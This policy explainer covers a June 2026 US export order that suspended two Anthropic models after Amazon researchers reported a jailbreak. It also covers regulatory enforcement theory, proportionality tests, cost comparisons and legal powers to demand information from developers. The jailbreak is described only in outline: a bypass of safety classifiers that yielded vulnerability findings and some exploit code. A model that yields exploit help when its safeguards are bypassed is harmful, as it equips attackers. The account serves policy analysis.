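# Government measures toward frontier AI developers short of export controls: information requests, output comparisons and required safety classifiers

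## The June 2026 export order on two AI models

A government that considers an AI model dangerous can impose an export control, which forbids giving the model to foreign persons or countries without a government licence. Milder measures include demanding information from the developer, testing whether other released models give the same dangerous outputs, and requiring the developer to filter requests more strictly. These measures mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability when they are released.

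On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report, called this the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had tightened its filters. It is hard to say whether milder measures could have achieved the same result, because there is little public evidence. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to go public and had a great deal to lose, or from officials and company insiders who spoke anonymously.

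### The two models and the Amazon report

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 generally, with what it describes as the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Safety classifiers are an important part of these safeguards. They are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous.

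Users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards, including classifiers, with prompts known as jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak obtains a specific behaviour that the developer meant to block, while a universal one unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it had warned at the launch that narrow jailbreaks affect every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find a universal one in time. It said no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 after thousands of hours of attempts. The testers included the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models.

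Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a way past its safeguards to make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest reconstruction of what happened next. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all companies' frontier models.

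According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. Nolan notes that one of Politico's unnamed sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, and Amazon has declined to discuss the matter.

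### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers export controls, can use to notify a company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. The requirement can take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

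The letter required a licence for sending either model outside the United States and for giving it to any foreign national, wherever that person was. The second requirement relies on the concept of a deemed export, under which the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access along with its customers. By about 10 p.m., Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone.

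Officials spoke to reporters mainly about the jailbreak, but Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter. He wrote of a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance.

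Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. On Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday, June 16, as Herrera and Nolan understood it, the talks had reached an impasse. They later resumed with different people leading them. Fortune (2026) carried a report that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stayed in the background to reduce friction.

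Lutnick first eased the order on June 26, in a second letter that Axios saw and described in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed under the full restriction.

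On June 30 a third letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the letter records three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to inform the government of malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for that decision and provides no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane is a law firm whose client sued over the order, so its judgement of the letter comes from one side of the dispute, but its description of the terms is the most detailed one in public.

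### Two accounts of June 12

David Sacks, a White House adviser who had earlier led its work on AI, gave the administration's account in a post on X on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak in the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order after Amodei declined. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior White House official told Politico, in a quote reprinted by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ..."

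In its June 12 statement, Anthropic did not mention any request to fix or withdraw the model. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A person on the company's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

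Despite the phrase "verbal evidence", Anthropic knew roughly what the technique was. It said in the same statement that it had reviewed a report it took to be the basis of the order, and Amazon had already told it about the jailbreak. Anthropic says the government did not explain why this technique threatened national security.

"Refused" is also stronger than some of the administration's own sources support. Cai and Haslett (2026) drew on two administration officials and a senior White House official for their Politico story, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, which another site carried as *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). They report that officials urged Anthropic to remove the model voluntarily and work with the government on the vulnerabilities. Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to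 pulling the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". An official who wanted the model down that afternoon could fairly take Amodei's response as a no, but a company still waiting for the evidence might say the same thing.

The government says it spent hours asking for a voluntary withdrawal before it issued the order. Accounts of the request differ. Sacks said it was to "fix or withdraw", while the official behind the first report of the order, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), spoke of asking Anthropic to pause the release. The timing is also disputed. An official placed the hours of talks early on Friday, but Herrera and Nolan's source on the Anthropic side said the warning came with no earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. If the 90-minute deadline is right, the offer to fix the flaw meant little in practice, because the improved classifier that Anthropic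 eventually built took more than two weeks of work with the government. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan report that, before the letter went out, anyone in government sent Anthropic a written request for data, compared Fable 5 with other models, or set a deadline long enough for a repair. This is only weak evidence that none of these things happened, since officials have described their side of the calls only in outline.

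It is also unclear how serious the flaw was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending their own systems ask every day. Her assessment is the closest thing to an outside check, although Anthropic showed her the report. The company's own account calls for some caution. Its first statement mentioned only minor, known vulnerabilities, and it did not acknowledge the exploit code until its June 30 post. Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), summarises public reporting as saying that the bypass gave access to capabilities such as finding previously unknown flaws, which contradicts Anthropic's description.

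Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. According to Nolan, Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

The only government testimony on record came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but "on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. He also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that an "is informed" letter does not need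 one. The report of the hearing includes no CAISI finding from before June 12, so Kessler claimed that the department had made an assessment without showing what was in it.

Anthropic and the administration had also been quarrelling for months. Anthropic had refused Pentagon contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, and the administration had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is contesting in court. Sacks denied that the export order was related to this dispute. The two sides also clashed over the Glasswing programme. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, that Anthropic then added about 50 more, and that officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. SK Telecom, which other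 press accounts named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, the Amazon report gave the administration an occasion for a step that part of it already wanted, and the order was less of a "last resort" than the events of that Friday alone suggest.

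Anthropic, however, claimed that it had followed the normal route. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved its deployment. Axios' source made a weaker claim, that Anthropic notified the government several times and the government did not object. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

### Is the use of a hosted model an export?

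Lawyers doubt that access to a hosted model is an export. Such a model runs on its developer's servers; the user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer. The export regulations define a deemed export as a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic has released nothing to a user of Fable 5, who never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), architecture or code. BIS has taken similar positions in the past. In a 2016 rule it explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, behind the bureau's consistent view that remote access to cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives also seems to have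 read the law this way. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and the bill would have little purpose if BIS already had that power.

The government could argue that access to a model slowly leaks its technology through distillation, the practice of putting a huge number of questions to a model and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with the analogy of object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein raises another possible argument, that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology where they contain information necessary to build something the regulations cover, such as tools for cyberattacks. This argument is harder to make because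 the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs. On the whole, Rozenshtein considers the legal framework "facially plausible".

The order's breadth is another problem. Commerce cited section 744.22 of the regulations, which covers military-intelligence users from specified countries, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for using those grounds to restrict every foreign person.

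On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for attorneys, sued the federal government in Washington over the order. The order had cut off members of Legion's development team in Canada, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to set the order aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Anthropic was not a party. A week later Commerce withdrew the order, and Legion dropped the suit once access had returned, according to a notice by its lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The dismissal left the export question undecided, and Commerce can still send another letter of the same kind.

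### What four members of Congress asked

While the models were offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions. The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), dated June 18. Several questions concern legal authority and the criteria for lifting the order. In others, the members ask, in effect, what Commerce had done before it imposed an export control. These questions bear directly on the three milder measures.

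In questions 4, 6 and 7, the members asked which technical evaluations supported the decision, when anyone in government first told Anthropic of a concern, and whether Anthropic received the factual basis for it. The corresponding measure is the information request, a voluntary or binding government demand that a developer hand over specified data, documents or answers. Anthropic had records worth requesting, because it had required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study jailbreaks. Those records might have helped test the suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used this jailbreak.

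Question 5 is whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer or model, whether other public models had it, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. Answering it requires a comparative output audit, which tests whether other released models can produce the outputs that caused concern in one model. The audit helps assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available models and tools. Anthropic says its own tests showed that weaker models could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. These claims do not strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic was comparing the outputs of one jailbreak and the official was comparing the models' overall capabilities.

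Question 7 also covers whether Commerce invited Anthropic to pause, restrict or repair the model before issuing a formal order, and whether the company had an opportunity to remedy the problem. Anthropic eventually supplied a stricter safety classifier aimed at the reported technique, which the company admits also blocks more harmless requests. A government can request or require such a repair while a model stays in use, but Anthropic made this one while the order was in force and Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone.

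## How to judge whether a measure is effective and proportionate

Whether Commerce should have tried a milder measure first depends on what that measure would have achieved and how much disruption the extra protection from an export order would justify. Regulators of factories, nursing homes and banks have long faced a similar choice. Theories of enforcement grew out of their experience and mainly concern the sequence in which a regulator should try its measures. Courts have developed a separate test, proportionality, to decide whether a measure is too severe.

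### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that regulators need both persuasion and punishment, and should ask when to use each. Regulators and academics had been arguing about whether persuasion is enough or whether companies obey the law only when they fear punishment. The book recommends a strategy called tit-for-tat. The regulator starts by cooperating, for example by explaining the problem and asking the company to fix it. If the company refuses or cheats, the regulator penalises it, then goes back to cooperating once the company complies.

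One argument for this strategy comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better by cooperating than by fighting, but each can gain in the short run by exploiting the other. A company can save money by evading the rules while the regulator trusts it. But if the two deal with each other repeatedly, a regulator that plays tit-for-tat loses only once before it retaliates, and the company usually gains more from steady cooperation.

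Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies led him to the same advice. The managers he met wanted to make money, but many also did costly things because the law required them, even when the risk of a penalty was close to zero. Opening with punishment insults such people and gives them a reason to resist, but a regulator that never punishes will be exploited by companies that care only about profit. The book cites Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience with the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War that 20% of firms would comply with any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would probably comply as long as the dishonest 5% faced a credible threat.

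The enforcement pyramid turns tit-for-tat into a series of steps. In the book's main example, the regulator begins with persuasion and then sends a warning letter. If that fails, it escalates through civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the company's licence and permanent revocation. It is a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. Ayres and Braithwaite expect the sanction at the top to keep most cases near the bottom, even if the regulator hardly ever uses it. A comparison of 96 Australian regulatory agencies found a group that had enormous powers and almost never used them, which they call "benign big guns". The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over a bank but relied on persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others.

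A severe sanction works badly on its own. If a regulator's only power is to take a television station off the air, the public will accept its use only for the worst offences, so the station can safely ignore warnings about lesser ones. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* therefore describes a hierarchy of lesser sanctions as crucial. These intermediate steps also discourage stalling. A company can often save money by delaying compliance and bargaining for concessions, but it saves less if the penalties rise while it waits. A government that can only choose between a phone call and an export order lacks these intermediate steps.

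The pyramid is harder to apply to frontier AI than to the nursing-home cases because it assumes that the company has broken a rule, and a frontier AI developer may not have. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, point out that a developer could probably have released a model as capable as Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos Preview to the public without warning and broken no law. An official who asks a developer to fix a jailbreak may therefore be asking for more than the law requires. The official can still start with a request and escalate, but needs to say what would count as compliance, because otherwise neither side can tell when the company has refused.

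### What tests in other industries found

The broadest review of the evidence is Van der Heijden (2020), *Responsive regulation in practice*. Of more than a thousand journal articles citing the book *Responsive Regulation*, it found only 30 that had directly measured how well the approach performed. These covered 24 examples, 19 of them forms of tit-for-tat. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight examples and worse in six. In the other ten, the result depended heavily on how individual officials applied it, how companies experienced it and what other reforms were under way. Half of the positive findings were not quantified.

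Estimates from air pollution enforcement favour escalating penalties for repeat offenders. The US Environmental Protection Agency imposes high fines on these offenders and designates them as high-priority violators. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) modelled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment under this system. It estimated that pollution damages would rise by 164% if the agency stopped escalating but kept total fines constant, and that fines would have to rise by 519% to hold damages constant without escalation. These figures come from simulating a policy that the agency never adopted, so they depend on whether the model correctly predicts how plants would react.

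Other studies found that regulators seldom practise responsive regulation. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked firms how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during an investigation, and found little tit-for-tat. Where it did occur, there was a little evidence that it changed firms' behaviour, but not their attitudes to compliance. In a study of Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that the minority of firms that saw the regulator as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes towards it.

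Part of the problem is that companies misread the regulator. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) found that inspectors treated comparable cases differently, and that companies tended to experience them as more coercive than they meant to be. Research on deterrence in general is not much firmer. *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies of corporate crime. Of the strategies used alone, only regulatory policy, as distinct from laws or punitive sanctions, had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and the result varied with the type of study.

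This evidence supports having a range of measures and being willing to escalate, but gives much less support to the idea that a regulator should always start with the mildest measure. Most of the evidence also comes from agencies that inspect many businesses under settled rules, whose situation is very different from that of a government dealing with a few AI developers.

### Proportionality in the courts

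Even a regulator that follows the pyramid perfectly can impose a measure that is too harsh for the problem. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) summarises this criticism by the legal scholar Karen Yeung. The pyramid bases the response on whether the company cooperates, so a cooperative company that causes widespread harm is treated leniently, while an uncooperative one can be punished severely for a minor breach. Officials gave this type of reason when they defended the June 2026 order by saying that Anthropic had refused to work with them, but a refusal to cooperate does not show how dangerous the jailbreak was.

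Proportionality starts from the harm and the restriction instead. German courts developed the test, and courts in the European Union, Canada and Britain now use versions of it. It usually has four steps:

1. Legitimate aim: the measure must serve a purpose that the government is entitled to pursue, such as preventing cyberattacks.
2. Suitability: the measure must be able to advance that aim. Withdrawing one model may fail here if attackers can get the same help from another.
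3. Necessity: no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well.
4. Balance: the benefits of the measure must outweigh the burden it places on the people and companies it affects.

In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court applied this test to a national security order against a single company. The Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank because its services might help Iran's nuclear programme. The court accepted that the aim was important but struck down the order because the Treasury had not justified singling out this bank when others posed a comparable risk.

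American courts have no general proportionality test. The closest equivalent for most agency decisions is review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to set aside actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a federal agency had dropped a requirement that cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts, after concluding that the belts would not work well. The Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must therefore examine the relevant facts, consider obvious alternatives and explain how the facts led to its choice, but it does not have to choose the mildest option that works.

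Congress has exempted action under the Export Control Reform Act from this review. Companies can still argue in court that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers, as Legion did, or that it violated the Constitution. If a measure restricts speech because of its content, the government must meet a stricter test and show that no less restrictive means would be as effective. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court kept a block on a law against online material harmful to minors because the government had not shown that filtering software would work less well than criminal penalties. This reasoning might extend to required safety classifiers, but the courts have not settled whether an AI model's output counts as protected speech. For now, an American export order on a model faces a weaker legal test than many ordinary regulations, and proportionality is mainly a standard that officials,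 Congress and the public can use to judge it.

### Comparing measures by expected cost

The balance step requires some way of comparing harms with costs. A simple rule is to choose the measure with the lowest total of expected remaining harm and cost:

Total = (probability of harm × size of harm × share of the harm that remains) + cost of the measure

The numbers in the following table are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars a day. In the low-risk example, a flaw in a model has a 20% chance of causing harm of 100 a day. In the high-risk example, it has a 90% chance of causing harm of 1,000 a day. A shutdown prevents all the harm but costs 30 a day in lost use of the model. A patch, such as a stricter safety classifier, costs 3 a day and prevents 80% of the harm.

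| Measure | Low-risk total per day | High-risk total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 900 |
| Patch | 4 + 3 = 7 | 180 + 3 = 183 |
| Shutdown | 0 + 30 = 30 | 0 + 30 = 30 |

In the low-risk example, the patch is the best choice, and a shutdown is worse than doing nothing. In the high-risk example, the shutdown is clearly best, because the patch leaves a fifth of the expected harm, which is still 180 a day. With these measures, the patch is the best choice when the expected harm (probability times size) is between 3.75 and 135 a day. Below that range, the patch costs more than the harm it prevents, and above it, the shutdown is the better choice.

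The example also shows why the necessity step cannot settle most disputes. Necessity rules out a harsh measure only if a milder one works equally well, and the patch stops 80% of the harm while the shutdown stops all of it. A shutdown would therefore pass the necessity step even in the low-risk example. It fails when harm prevented is weighed against cost, because replacing the patch with a shutdown prevents an extra 4 of harm at an extra cost of 27. In the high-risk example, the same extra cost prevents an extra 180 of harm.

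A patch also takes time to build. Until it is ready, the model must be either left on or shut down, and shutting it down costs less only if the expected daily harm from leaving it on exceeds the shutdown's cost of 30 a day. The rule would keep the low-risk model running while the developer builds the patch and take the high-risk model offline at once.

The hard part is finding realistic numbers. The harm in the formula has to be the marginal risk, because a shutdown prevents much less harm than the table assumes if attackers would switch to another model. The cost must include the benefits that users lose, including any security work the model helps with. The rule also does not account for who bears these losses, which matters to a court if most of them fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

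Some people reject this kind of calculation for catastrophic risks, arguing that if a harm such as human extinction counts as infinite, even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock consider this argument sound in theory but unhelpful for AI policy, because powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and restricting it in democracies would not stop research elsewhere. They are more sympathetic to the European Union's version of the precautionary principle, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. A government can adopt that approach and still give extra weight to very large losses, as long as it explains how much extra weight it gives them.

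### Does the pyramid suit frontier AI?

Moving up the pyramid takes time, and a dangerous model can cause lasting damage before the regulator reaches the second step. A developer can cut off access to a hosted model within hours, but it cannot recall attack code that a user has already obtained. Baldwin and Black accept that regulators may be right to go straight to the higher levels when a risk is potentially catastrophic. The rule above leads to the same conclusion in the high-risk example. Starting with persuasion is therefore a default for cases where the expected harm is modest or the company can fix the flaw quickly.

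A regulator can also start with severe measures and ease them later. When officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu introduced a new energy-efficiency regulation, they began with formal, coercive enforcement and became more flexible once they knew the firms and their plans. Van der Heijden's review calls this an "inverse" pyramid and lists increased energy savings by Chinese firms among the substantial successes. Easing enforcement can be difficult because, as Baldwin and Black note, harsh sanctions can damage the relationships that persuasion depends on. However, the June order shows that a government can withdraw a severe measure within weeks, although 18 days is a long time for the customers who lost access.

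Tit-for-tat also depends on repeated dealings. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will fail with a profit-seeking company that meets the regulator only once, because it has every reason to cheat. The frontier AI industry has few companies, but each tends to release one model after another, and a developer that misleads the government about one model will need the government's trust for the next. Having so few companies makes it easier for officials to get to know each one. But if a single release can earn a company billions or cause a disaster, the prospect of better relations next year may not restrain it. Close relations also risk regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite would counter this by giving public interest groups a formal role, though critics doubt that such groups could be representative.

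The theory works best when one regulator sends one company a clear message. Baldwin and Black found that British regulators' enforcement duties often overlapped, and warned that companies may not know which regulator to listen to or what it wants. In June, officials from several parts of the US government dealt with Anthropic, and accounts of what they asked for conflict.

The most serious objection is that a regulator may not know enough to judge whether to escalate. It needs to know how dangerous the flaw is and whether the company's repair works, and an AI developer usually knows far more about both. Relying on the company's word is risky. Baldwin and Black describe how Britain's fishing quota system depended heavily on fishermen reporting their own catches, so under-reporting was extensive and nobody could measure how well enforcement worked.

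Officials can also use the decision rule to estimate the value of better information. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they see a 10% chance that they face the high-risk example above and a 90% chance that they face the low-risk one. The expected harm is then 108 a day. Without further information, their best choice is the patch, at a total of 24.6 a day, or 246 over ten days. If they knew which example they faced, they could choose the right measure each time, and the average total would fall to 9.3 a day. Shutting the model down for one day to find out, then choosing correctly for the other nine, would bring the ten-day total to about 114. The pause stops being worthwhile if the answer takes more than about seven days. This assumes that the patch is ready and the answer is reliable, but it shows why speed matters. A government that has to write its questions, find experts and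 argue about its powers during a crisis may lose most of the benefit of asking.

Winter and Bullock build a general strategy, "radical optionality", on this point. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend freely on the ability to regulate it well later. Information-gathering is near the top of their list. Developers would report sensitive details of their models to the government and publish less sensitive ones, auditors would check the claims, and employees could report serious dangers without fear of retaliation. Winter and Bullock also want more government testing, better-paid technical staff and secure channels for sharing what officials learn. They want governments to start early because recruiting experts and setting up such channels takes years. They expect that "the better informed the government is, the less heavy-handed its response" in an emergency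 will have to be.

This last claim is plausible, but Winter and Bullock do not test it, and a well-informed government could also find more reasons to intervene. They discuss a version of this worry, that officials who receive new tools will look for ways to use them. They answer that reporting duties and evaluations give officials little direct power over a company, and that elected politicians can supervise how officials use them. They leave broader emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them. On the burden of reporting, they cite an abandoned BIS proposal that would have required about five companies to email the bureau once every few months. According to the essay, the companies did not object to the basic idea when BIS consulted on it, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports.

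Threatening severe sanctions can make it harder to gather information. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, inspectors who acted as friendly persuaders learned much more than those who acted as tough enforcers, and staff often pointed the friendly inspectors to problems that head office had refused to fix. But he also thought that people would have less reason to come forward if the agency never punished anyone. A developer that expects an honest answer to lead straight to an export order has a strong reason to say as little as the law allows. Officials can reduce this problem by telling the company in advance how they will use its answers and what it could do to avoid a harsher measure.

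## Legal powers to demand information from developers

Officials can ask a developer for information without any legal power, and developers often answer. In the United States, a developer commits a crime if it knowingly lies to a federal agency about something important, even when it answers voluntarily. But a developer that stays silent, delays or answers only the easy questions breaks no law unless a statute requires it to reply.

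The table lists the main powers US federal and EU authorities have to compel an answer. In every case, the authority making the demand sets the deadline, although a company can ask a court to intervene.

| Power | Who can use it | What the questions must relate to | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | The president, who has delegated it to the Commerce Department | Administering the Act, including studies of industries that matter to defence | Fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
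| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A company's business and practices | About $700 a day, starting 30 days after a notice of default |
| Civil investigative demand | The FTC | A suspected violation of consumer protection or competition law | None until a judge orders the company to comply |
| Export Control Reform Act | The Commerce Department | Enforcing export controls | Contempt of court after a judge's order; fines for withholding records that exporters must keep |
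| Congressional subpoena | A House or Senate committee | A subject on which Congress could legislate | A fine and up to a year in prison, if the Justice Department prosecutes |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | The European Commission | Compliance with the AI Act | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry towards military needs. It has since widened the Act's definition of national defence several times. Section 705 allows the president to collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to inspect records and to take sworn testimony. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has reliable data.

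For most of the Act's history, the government used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a review of legal powers that could apply to AI, notes that BIS last surveyed the American AI sector in this way in 1994. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI instead directed Commerce to use the Act to require continuing reports from companies developing powerful models with both civilian and military uses. Commerce said it had begun collecting such reports, particularly safety test results, by late January 2024, but it did not publish the details.

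Republican politicians and some industry groups questioned whether this was legal, arguing that the Act is about producing goods, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considers these arguments weak but accepts that reporting without an end date was unusual for a power that officials had mostly used for single surveys. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to those surveys in peacetime as an intrusion into private business.

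In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule under section 705. A company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or planned to do so within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report as well. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer and seven days to reply to any follow-up questions.

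BIS never issued a final version. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the proposed rule lapsed with it. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 intact, so a later president could revive the scheme without new legislation.

The rule would have been too slow to get officials answers to new questions in a dispute like the one over Fable 5, which lasted 18 days. It would have helped mainly beforehand. If Anthropic had been filing quarterly reports, officials would probably have known before June 12 how it had tested its safeguards and how often testers got past them, and would have had contacts at the company who were used to answering such questions.

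Section 705 also has an expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress had extended the Act only until September 30, 2026. A few sections are permanent, but the report's 2025 edition does not list section 705 among them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts two lapses of the Act in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes Trump using another part of the Act on October 22, 2026, to support oil production. That part was also due to expire on September 30, which suggests that Congress had renewed the Act by October 22.

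### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order companies to answer written questions under oath, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to study the investments and partnerships between them, and gave them 45 days to reply. Its staff published a report a year later. The FTC usually sends these orders to fewer than ten companies, because an agency that puts the same questions to ten or more generally needs clearance from the White House budget office. This limit matters little for frontier AI because there are so few developers.

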